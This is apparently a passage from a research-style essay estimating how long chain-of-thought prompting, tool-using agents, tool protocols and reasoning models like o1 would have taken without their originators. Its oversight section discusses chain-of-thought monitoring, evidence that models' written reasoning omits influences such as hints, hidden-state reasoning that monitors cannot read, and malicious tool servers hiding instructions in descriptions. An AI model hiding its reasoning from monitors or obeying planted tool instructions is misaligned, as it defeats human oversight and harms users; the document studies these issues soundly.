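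It is hard to say what this would have changed. The first side cited PaLM as a model that Google had trained to write such steps, but Wei's results with PaLM came from prompts alone. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on steps that other models had written, and later models such as OpenAI's o1 learned to produce long chains by themselves. An earlier start on this would have helped, but the models of 2020 made so many mistakes that their written steps would have been poor training material. The delay probably set the field back by a few months, much less than eighteen.

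### Separate estimates for discovery and adoption

GPT-3's first users took only about five weeks to discover chain-of-thought prompting. As with the transformer, the best guess is that someone else would have needed about as long again. The true figure may be lower, because thousands of people were using the model and several posted similar finds that year, though it is hard to tell how many of them had read the same threads. If only the first few users had missed the idea, a reasonable upper limit is seven months, the time between the first posts and Reynolds and McDonell's prompt. If every hobbyist had missed it, the scratchpad paper would still have arrived sixteen and a half months after those posts, unless the hobbyists had influenced it.

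| Version of the idea | First done | Estimated lag | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on worked solutions | 2017 | 1 year | 0 to 3 years |
| Prompting a model to write steps | July 2020 | 1 month | A few days to 7 months |
| Showing on standard tests that this works | January 2022 | 4 months | 1 month to 1 year |

The first row is the least certain. Kojima and colleagues list a 2019 project that trained a model to write explanations for commonsense questions, but its team may have known Ling's work. The last row assumes that Wei's team never ran its experiments. Nye's team had already tested prompts with worked examples, OpenAI had just published GSM8K with written solutions, and GPT-3 had opened to the public. With so many people so close to the idea, a wait of more than a year seems unlikely.

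Adoption took much longer. About twenty-one months passed between the first posts and the spring of 2022, when Google used the method to present PaLM and other researchers began to build on it. Counting from Ling's paper, it took almost five years. Most of the delay came from the wait for bigger models and convincing measurements.

### Readable steps as a means of oversight

The players wanted correct sums, and most of the researchers wanted higher scores. But people can read the steps because they are in ordinary language, which later became important for safety. Wei and colleagues mentioned this as an advantage, while warning that the steps might not fully explain how the model reached its answer. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, offered prizes for text adventures annotated with the narrator's thoughts, because it wanted to train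 models whose thoughts people could read. Models with visible reasoning arrived within three years, though apparently not through training on such stories.

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from AI companies, universities and safety institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a second program can read a model's steps and catch a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. They called this opportunity fragile, because further training could make the steps harder to read or less faithful to the model's reasoning, and developers could switch to designs that don't write the steps down.

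Whether monitoring works depends on how closely the written steps match the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes experiments that suggest they match only loosely. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60% of the steps in leading open models had very little effect on answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered the scores.

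A 2024 study from New York University found that rows of dots could replace readable steps. Dots were useless in Wei's experiment, probably because his team only prompted models to produce them, while the New York team trained its models to use them. A model can therefore learn to do useful computation while writing meaningless text, even if it doesn't do so by default.

Most of these findings show that steps can be unnecessary, which is a smaller problem for a monitor than steps that hide something. People also write down more than they need, and a step that repeats a calculation may have no effect because the first attempt was correct. A more worrying result comes from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of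 the time.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results of another critical study, by researchers at Apple, reflected a quirk of training that newer models don't have. The study tested whether models can solve long puzzles, so his reply doesn't settle whether the steps they write reflect how they reached their answers. Outsiders can't easily check this in the newest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw steps. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, it published a rewritten summary.

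The best evidence for monitoring is that models still need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. The newer edition of Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* summarises a 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues, who measured what leading models can do without writing any reasoning. The models solved about half of the three-minute problems. An elaborate plan to deceive someone would probably take longer than that, so some trace of it should appear in the text. This protection weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing, and a model might still disguise what it writes.

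The name "chain of thought" may have made people trust the steps a model writes too much. Wei and colleagues chose it because the text mimics a person working towards an answer, although they left open whether the network reasons. Kambhampati's group has since published a paper asking researchers to stop treating such text as thought. Nye's term, "scratchpad", would have suggested rough notes that may or may not matter. If it had caught on, researchers might have tested earlier whether the steps mattered, though engineers would presumably have trained the same models under either name.

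### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also do the extra computation without writing it out in words. In 2018 a group that included Jakob Uszkoreit, who had started the transformer project, proposed the universal transformer, which can run the same layers a varying number of times before producing an output. Nye and colleagues presented the scratchpad as a simpler way to get this benefit without changing the network. Researchers later returned to hidden computation. In 2024 Hao and colleagues trained a model to feed its internal vector back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word, and in 2025 Geiping and colleagues repeated a block of layers, a technique called recurrent depth. A vector can hold more information than a single word, but people can't read it.

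A different originator would probably not have given the field hidden reasoning first, though it was possible in principle. Hidden reasoning requires a new network and expensive training, and its value would have been uncertain until someone had built a large one. Written steps worked on an existing model, and anyone could try them in a few minutes. GPT-3 had also been trained on many human explanations, so it could already imitate worked solutions. Almost any group that started from a large language model would have found the readable version first, so its form owed little to the particular people who found it.

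Models may not keep reasoning in readable text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September 2026 report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. The more a model reasons this way, the less a monitor can learn from the text. Companies that depend on readable steps for oversight would then have to give up some performance to keep them. Nobody faced that choice while writing the steps down was also the best way to get the right answer.

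## How long tool-using agents would have waited

A tool-using agent can check a fact or find out today's weather, which a language model that only writes out its steps can't do. Between December 2021 and March 2023, at least ten projects and products connected language models to search engines, calculators, web browsers or robots. Six of the ten came at least partly from Google or OpenAI, so there were fewer independent discoveries than the dates suggest. People couldn't leave such a system alone with a long task until roughly two years later.

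### The loop of thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its best-known form. The model writes a thought and then an action. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text, and the model continues from there. The table below shows a shortened version of an example that the team wrote by hand for its prompt. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into.

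| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building; no mention of the eastern sector |
| Look for the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" on the page | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | Two different regions have this name |
| Choose the American one | Search "High Plains (United States)" | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
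| This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

Let c be all the text so far. An ordinary agent chooses its next action a with probability π(a | c) from a set A of actions that affect the outside world. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought from L doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to c and so influences later choices.

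The model only writes text, so the surrounding software scans it for an agreed pattern and turns it into a program call. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) describes a system built at Google in which the model, when asked about New York's weather, writes a request that names the city, followed by a marker. When the marker appears, the software pauses the model, sends the request to a weather service and pastes in the forecast, which the model uses to write its answer. Google's chatbot LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) begins each output with a word that determines whether the rest goes to the tools or to the user.

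A model can make mistakes when it has to extract the right request from ordinary language. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at the Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a network to pass sums to a calculator. After training only on single-digit additions, it handled nine-digit ones perfectly, while GPT-3 on its own got about 26% of four-digit additions right. But a version trained on numerals got only 16% right when the numbers were spelled out as words, because it passed the calculator the wrong sums.

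### Results from ReAct and Toolformer

Yao and colleagues used the largest version of PaLM and gave it one to six worked examples per prompt. ReAct's clearest success was in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding a paper and examining it under a lamp. It completed 71% of the games with its best prompt and 57% on average across six prompts. The best result without thoughts was 45%, and an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task completed 37%. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier system and 60% for human experts.

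ReAct did less well on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. It got 27.4% right, slightly below the 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without searches. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures examined and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including some in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Letting the model switch between the two methods raised the score to 35.1%, still about half that of systems trained specifically for the task.

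The thoughts may not have caused the improvement in ALFWorld. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success to examples that closely resembled the test problems, and reports that changes as small as using synonyms could hurt the method's performance. Yao's team had found that removing the thoughts from otherwise identical examples gave worse results with all six prompts. Both findings could be correct if the newer models in the later study depended less on written thoughts. The loop is useful even if the exact ReAct format isn't.

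Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model at Meta to decide for itself when a tool would help:

1. The model reads ordinary web text and, after seeing a few examples, inserts possible calls to a calculator, a search engine or another tool.
2. Software runs each call and records the result.
3. The team keeps a call only if its result makes the following words easier to predict.
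4. The model trains on the text with the surviving calls in place.

For step 3, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow. If L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, the team keeps the call when

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. For example, a question about the length of the Nile reduced the loss by 2.08 just before a sentence gave the figure. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", the model pointlessly divided 85 by 23, which increased the loss by 0.02.

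The resulting model had 6.7 billion parameters, about a twenty-sixth as many as GPT-3.

| Test | Toolformer with tools | Toolformer with tools switched off | GPT-3 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (ASDiv) | 40.4% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 53.5% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 46.7% | 65.9% |

The calculator helped Toolformer a lot, but a single search was often not enough to answer a trivia question. Toolformer couldn't rephrase a failed search or pass one tool's result to another. Schick's team also limited it to one call per question to keep it from getting stuck in a loop. It therefore used tools but wasn't an agent in the full sense.

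### Networks that called functions before 2021

*Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) surveyed neural networks that could already call functions. One of them, the neural programmer of November 2015, answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. To make the choice trainable, it ran every operation and took a weighted average of the results, as attention does. If it gave addition a weight of 70% and multiplication 30%, the numbers 3 and 4 would produce 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.5. Training could then gradually shift the weight towards the right operation. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) appeared within days and described another network that ran programs, though it had to learn from examples of correct programs.

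This trick doesn't work for most useful tools, because actions like sending an email can't be partly done. Olah and Carter described the cycle of acting, observing and acting again, and saw that the hard part was learning which action to take. Language models made this much easier, because they are trained on so many instructions and descriptions of people doing things that they can often pick a sensible action without practice.

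Researchers working on text games were the first to take advantage of this. In 2020 Shunyu Yao, who later led the ReAct project, and colleagues used GPT-2 to suggest commands in text adventures, while a second network chose among them. In April 2021 Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret trained GPT-2 to play ALFWorld by itself. Their model chose an action, read the result and then chose another, so a language model was working as an agent eight months before the better-known cluster began.

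### The cluster of 2021 to 2023

The cluster began at OpenAI with *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to search the web, follow links and quote pages in support of its answers. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing this and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

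LaMDA looked up facts to correct its own draft replies. SayCan chose a robot's actions by multiplying a language model's estimate of how useful each action would be by another network's estimate of the chance that the robot could do it. ACT-1, from the startup Adept, operated web pages in response to typed requests. OpenAI's plugins let ChatGPT call outside services such as travel sites. Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards built around GPT-4, split a user's goal into tasks and tried to complete them one after another.

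| System | Date | Origin | Acts again after a result | Link to earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 17 December 2021 | OpenAI | Yes | Cites earlier search and browser agents |
| LaMDA's toolset | 20 January 2022 | Google | Yes, up to a set limit | Cites WebGPT |
| SayCan | 4 April 2022 | Google | Yes | Same employer as LaMDA |
| MRKL | 3 May 2022 | AI21 Labs | Sometimes | None known |
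| TALM | 24 May 2022 | Google | No | Cites SayCan, thanks a LaMDA author |
| ACT-1 | 14 September 2022 | Adept | Yes | Several founders came from Google |
| ReAct | 6 October 2022 | Princeton and Google | Yes | Cites WebGPT and SayCan |
| Toolformer | 9 February 2023 | Meta | No | Cites WebGPT, LaMDA, TALM and ReAct |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | OpenAI | Yes | Same company as WebGPT |
| Auto-GPT | 30 March 2023 | Independent developer | Yes | Runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 |

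Citations are an imperfect guide to independence. The LaMDA paper cites WebGPT but came out only 34 days later, and Thoppilan and colleagues had already paid people to write or correct 40,000 turns of conversation. They had probably designed the toolset before they heard of WebGPT. The TALM paper cites neither WebGPT nor LaMDA, but in it Parisi and colleagues thank Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the LaMDA paper, for early brainstorming. So TALM is probably less independent of LaMDA than LaMDA is of WebGPT.

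On this reading, three of the ten systems are probably independent discoveries: WebGPT, LaMDA's toolset and MRKL. SayCan might be a fourth, if choosing a robot's next movement counts as the same idea. Even WebGPT and LaMDA both have ties to the inventors of the neural programmer. One of them, Quoc Le, co-authored the LaMDA paper, and the WebGPT team thanks another, Arvind Neelakantan, for discussions.

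Self-ask, which is not in the table, resembles ReAct more closely than anything listed there. Ofir Press and colleagues published it in the same week of October 2022 as ReAct. In self-ask, a model writes follow-up questions that a search engine can answer. It dealt only with questions, not with games or shopping, but it combined written reasoning with searches in much the same way. By February 2023 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Augmented Language Models*.

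### Whether capability or invention was the bottleneck

Dependable agents needed more than the invention of the loop, since they did not arrive soon after ReAct. Auto-GPT made the loop widely available within six months of ReAct. It became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but users found that it often repeated the same steps or lost track of its goal.

An agent's errors accumulate as they do in a chain of thought, and some ALFWorld games take an expert more than 50 steps. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, raising its accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate over 50 steps from about 8% to 61%. Modest improvements in a model can therefore turn an agent from a toy into a useful product without any change to the loop.

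SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, allows a more direct test. In 2024 a Princeton group tried GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of its problems. The model solved 2.7% when it received relevant files and answered in one go, 11% when it could work in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands the group had designed for it. In 2025 the group released a simple agent about 100 lines long. On a different set of 500 problems, it solved about 22% with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 and 74% with Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later. The loop and the better commands clearly helped, but a year of progress in models added much more.

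By 2026 developers routinely gave agents long programming tasks, and most of the improvement since 2023 had come from the models. But that improvement depended partly on the invention, because developers increasingly trained their models to use tools, with rewards for completing tasks, and they could do so only because someone had thought of the loop. Yao and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. When they merely prompted PaLM models with 8 or 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct did best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the larger one prompted with any of the four methods.

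A lack of model capability did not delay single tool calls. Parisi and colleagues used T5, a model family Google first released in 2019. With a search tool, a T5 model with 220 million parameters answered questions better than a 3-billion-parameter one without it. Schick and colleagues started from GPT-J, which had been public for twenty months, and found that most tools began to help at around 775 million parameters, roughly the size of a GPT-2 model from 2019. Somebody could have built either system at least a year earlier.

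One likely reason nobody did is that many researchers were training the search and the answer together as one smooth mathematical function, which rules out an ordinary search engine. Nakano's team gave up joint training and used Microsoft's Bing. So capability was the bottleneck for dependable agents, but mostly not for simple tool use, where better models mattered less than someone deciding to try it.

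### Estimates for the agent loop

Without WebGPT, LaMDA's toolset would have shown at most 34 days later that a language model could search repeatedly, if LaMDA was independent of WebGPT. By the method used earlier for attention, that one gap is compatible with a mean wait of between 11 days and 22 months. If MRKL was also independent, two further discoveries came within 137 days of WebGPT, or about one every ten weeks, which narrows the 90% range for the mean to between one and thirteen months. MRKL is a looser match, though, because it relied on a separate network to choose the tool.

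Some people contributed to several of these ideas. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, suggested the WebGPT project with Beth Barnes. If Christiano had worked in another field, RLHF and tool-using agents might both have come later, though LaMDA would have limited the delay for agents.

| Version of the idea | First done | Estimated lag | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that acts in a loop | By April 2021 | 3 months | 0 to 8 months |
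| Searching the live web in a loop | December 2021 | 1 month | 0 to 5 months |
| Training a model on calls that it found useful | May 2022 | 6 months | 1 month to 1 year |
| Prompting a model to alternate thoughts and actions | October 2022 | 1 month | A few days to 6 months |

These figures are judgements. The first reflects a Google project from September 2021, which WebGPT cites, that trained a system to make a series of searches. The third is the longest because Toolformer came nearly nine months after TALM and was written with knowledge of it. Dependable agents don't have a single first date, but adoption took more than three years, from WebGPT to the coding agents of 2025. Removing any one inventor of the loop would hardly have changed this, because developers still needed better models.

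### Connection standards

An agent needs a way to reach other software. If ten applications each need to use a hundred tools and every pair requires its own connector, programmers must write 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 110 in total. This saving gives companies a strong reason to agree on a standard, whoever proposes it.

The first serious attempt at a standard for connecting models to tools failed. OpenAI's plugins relied on a file that described what each service could do, and in May 2023 Microsoft announced that it would use the same format. OpenAI shut the plugins down less than a year later. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, under which an application requests a list of functions from a tool's server, passes their descriptions to the model, and sends the model's chosen call back to the server.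 OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within five months. If Anthropic hadn't published it, another company would probably have proposed a similar standard within a year or so, since OpenAI had already tried.

The protocol's details could easily have been different. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check whether a user had permission, and its developers added one in March 2025. The model also reads each tool's description as ordinary text, so a malicious server can hide instructions there. A group of banks would probably have started with permissions and might have produced a safer protocol that spread more slowly. Once thousands of tools use a protocol, changing its basic design is hard.

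Agents could also have relied on screens made for people, as ACT-1 tried to do. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) noted that the models of the time could not directly move a mouse or press keys. Anthropic released a model that could do both in October 2024, a month before it released its protocol. If models had learned to use screens two years earlier, companies would have had less need for a protocol.

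### Human approval and autonomous products

The early researchers mostly avoided the question of approval by limiting what an agent could do. WebGPT could search and follow links but not fill in forms, so it couldn't edit Wikipedia to create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training. ReAct's shop was a simulation, so no purchases were real.

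Auto-GPT had fewer such limits. By default it asked the user to approve every command, but a continuous mode turned these requests off. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, from February 2025, also asks before it changes files or runs most commands unless the user relaxes the rules. Approving fifty steps one by one takes much of the time an agent is supposed to save, and people who approve everything soon stop reading. Yao and colleagues tried having a person edit the model's thoughts instead. In one failed ALFWorld game, the person deleted a false statement from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. This was far less work than choosing dozens of actions, but few products adopted the approach. ReAct's format has lasted better, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, still describes it as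 a general method.

Companies also had to decide whether to sell an assistant or a replacement for a worker. Barnett and colleagues expect competition to force them towards replacement, and more reliable models make that easier. At a 61% success rate, somebody has to check everything, which favours an assistant. But the startup Cognition didn't wait for reliability. In March 2024 it introduced its agent Devin as an AI software engineer, when Devin could solve about 14% of the SWE-bench problems it was tested on. GitHub was still selling Copilot mainly as a programmer's helper, even though its owner, Microsoft, had access to OpenAI's best models.

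## What the fast followers of GPT-3 and o1 show

DeepMind trained a better language model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek matched it in about four months. Both rivals knew what OpenAI had achieved, so these short gaps show how quickly they could follow OpenAI, but don't establish that it was easy to replace.

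### Scaling laws and the date of GPT-3

GPT-3 had the same basic design as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters. The argument for building something so large came from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors shrink as its developers spend more on training. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported that loss falls as a power of compute:

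L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the model's average loss when it predicts text, and C is the training compute, assuming developers use it efficiently. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a hundred times as much lowers it by 21%. These gains are small, but the pattern held over more than a millionfold range of compute, so a company could use the formula to predict the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it, though not what the model would be able to do.

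In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a late 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier examined how GPT-3 affected other developers. To find out how early GPT-3 was, he estimated when experts would have expected a model trained with that much compute, given only what they knew just before May 2020. He averaged three such estimates.

| Basis | Expected delay after May 2020 | Weight |
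|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 months | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher who had trained large models | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. It is largely a compromise between the first two estimates, which use the same data but differ by almost two years. The first is based on when a typical notable model would have used as much compute as GPT-3, and the second on when an unusually large one would have. Cottier reasonably gave the second more weight, since the largest model of its time is not typical.

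The range is also too narrow. Cottier took one standard deviation, ten months, as the 90% margin for each estimate, although a 90% margin is normally about 1.6 standard deviations. Correcting this alone widens the range to between 1 and 21 months. It should be wider still, as he acknowledges, because the estimates aren't independent.

GPT-3 could be ahead of the trend and still have rivals, so Cottier separately estimated how much it sped up DeepMind and Google. He started from 11 months and reduced it to 6, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He gave a wide 90% range of 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

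Cottier used the same six-month figure to estimate how long another group would have taken to find a model like GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI hadn't published. The two estimates don't fit together well. DeepMind finished training its model, Gopher, in December 2020. If GPT-3 had brought Gopher forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished in about June 2021, thirteen months after GPT-3's publication. A wait of only six months would have required a third group to succeed before DeepMind, and no such group is known.

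A wait of about a year from publication fits the dates better and is well within Cottier's range. The wait would be about a year and a half if we count from when OpenAI finished training GPT-3, which Cottier guesses, with low confidence, was in October 2019.

### Whether anyone else was building a GPT-3

The best evidence for an independent rival comes from DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that people there had started scaling up language models for alignment research soon after he arrived in October 2019, before GPT-3 was public. But Irving had come from OpenAI, so DeepMind's early start may not have been fully independent. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", which suggests that DeepMind's Gopher would have come later without GPT-3.

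Cottier gives another reason to think a rival might have been close. The scaling laws paper came out four months before GPT-3, just long enough for a group with models the size of GPT-2 to prepare, train and evaluate a much larger one. Such a group would have been a fast follower, though, because it would have learned the main insight from OpenAI.

One senior OpenAI employee described the months of delay before publication as nerve-racking because another laboratory might publish first. Structural biologists overestimated their risk of being scooped by a factor of about nine, so this worry isn't strong evidence that a rival existed.

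Judging by the release dates, however, most of the companies that built comparable models probably started after seeing GPT-3. Nobody announced one until the South Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a year after GPT-3, and then several appeared in quick succession. By Cottier's estimates, a year is more than enough time for such a project.

A rival might have had a model similar to GPT-3 and not published it because OpenAI had published first. Cottier thinks this is less than 50% likely, because the rival would probably have improved its model and published within six months, and nobody did. But DeepMind waited a year after training Gopher before it published, so six months without a publication is weak evidence of what companies had in private.

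The obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 differed from one developer to another. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and that scaling them up would improve them predictably. Turc thought someone would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but wasn't sure that Google would have made it a priority. The volunteers at EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 but couldn't get enough GPUs.

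Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. Meta needed only 78 days to produce it, including 33 days of training, but released it 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that by then better chips and software had cut the cost of the final training run from about $12 million to $1.7 million. The 23-month gap mostly reflects when Meta decided to copy GPT-3, so it would be a poor guide to how long Meta would have taken to think of GPT-3 itself.

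Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the followers. OpenAI had tried to avoid it by writing a deliberately dull paper and publishing no blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks. In July 2020, people with early access began posting examples on Twitter, and the most popular showed GPT-3 writing working software. Posts mentioning GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July.

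Cottier couldn't tell whether rivals responded to the paper, to these demonstrations or to rumours they had heard earlier. If the demonstrations mattered most, OpenAI sped up its rivals mainly by letting outsiders use the model, and publishing the paper alone would have had less effect.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. It also published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think.

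OpenAI's announcement of o1 left out the training problems, the algorithm and the source of the rewards. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. But outsiders could still work out a good deal. *o1 a technical primer* reports that the computer scientist Sasha Rush pointed out how much the announcement's wording revealed. The primer itself concludes that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and learned to search within its written reasoning, which was the simplest approach available.

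DeepSeek published a full method four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained their first version, R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem.
2. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.
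3. Training makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to a number called the advantage.

If r is a solution's reward, then

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and we ignore the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

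The method needs a model that is already fairly good, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its answers are wrong and get the same reward. If all problems are equally hard, a model that solves 15.6% of them will get all 16 attempts at a problem wrong 7% of the time, and a model that solves 1% will do so 85% of the time. So the same experiment would probably have given disappointing results on hard problems with the models of 2021.

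### What the followers already had

The basic idea was at least two years older than o1. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, in which a model writes solutions, trains on the ones that reach the right answer and repeats the process. A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way scored 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained to give only answers.

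Others came closer in 2024. In January a team at ByteDance used reinforcement learning to reward written reasoning that led to correct answers. In February DeepSeek introduced the algorithm it later used for R1, though with rewards from a learned model, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 47% to 52%. In July Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which had learned from proofs that a computer could check and solved olympiad problems well enough for a silver medal. In August DeepSeek trained its own theorem prover on feedback from a proof checker.

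Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with this type of reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. That description was given after o1, when the goal was easier to recognise, but the projects of 2024 support it. Several groups had therefore found reinforcement learning on checkable answers before September 2024. OpenAI's o1 added proof that a general language model would keep improving if a company trained it this way for long enough and let it write very long solutions.

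DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1's release. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi k1.5. Both models scored slightly higher on AIME than OpenAI had reported for o1.

| Original | Follower | What the follower achieved | Follower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, DeepMind | A better model, not yet published | 7 months |
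| GPT-3 | HyperCLOVA, Naver | The first comparable model announced | 12 months |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, Meta | A deliberate copy | 23 months |
| o1, September 2024 | R1 preview, DeepSeek | Similar maths scores | 69 days |
| o1 | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | Similar scores, with published methods | 130 days |

Two teams finished on the same day, but both had seen o1, so the timing is not good evidence of independent multiple discovery. When an announcement sets several teams to work on the same problem at once, they will tend to get results at the same time, even if none of them would have started without it.

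Flood Sung, one of the researchers behind Kimi k1.5, wrote that when the project began, Moonshot had known for more than a year that long chains of thought worked. A colleague had used them to teach a small model arithmetic. The company had instead prioritized models that could read long documents, mainly because long outputs were expensive. It changed its mind after o1 came out. Moonshot had found part of the idea independently, but probably wouldn't have acted on it that autumn without o1.

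The evidence on DeepSeek is more mixed. It had the algorithm, experience with checkable rewards, and a strong new base model, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. R1 followed within four weeks, so its timing may have depended more on V3 than on o1. But the first version of the R1 paper credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. DeepSeek may also have had hints before o1 came out in September, since Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had a secret reasoning project resembling STaR.

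DeepSeek-V3 had also learned a little from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models, although the team hadn't added such text on purpose. This may have made the base model better at reasoning, but most of any improvement can't have come from o1, because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden.

Without o1, another laboratory would probably have published a comparable reasoning model about eight months later, though the delay could have been anywhere from three to eighteen months. Three months is plausible because DeepSeek would have had V3 by December and was likely to try its existing algorithm on it. Eighteen months is plausible because a team might have tried the method briefly, seen modest gains and stopped. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its score jumped after step 8,200, when the team doubled the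 permitted length of its solutions. A team that had seen OpenAI's graphs would find it easier to keep paying for such a long run.

### How a demonstration shortens the search

A rival's example saves a follower most of the time it would have spent choosing a project and finding an approach that works. Suppose a laboratory has five plausible ways to improve a model's reasoning, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. If it tries them in random order, it will succeed after nine months on average. If a rival's announcement points to the right one, the laboratory will need only three months. If it would also have spent six months deciding whether to start without the announcement, its counterfactual lag would be fifteen months, five times the follower gap.

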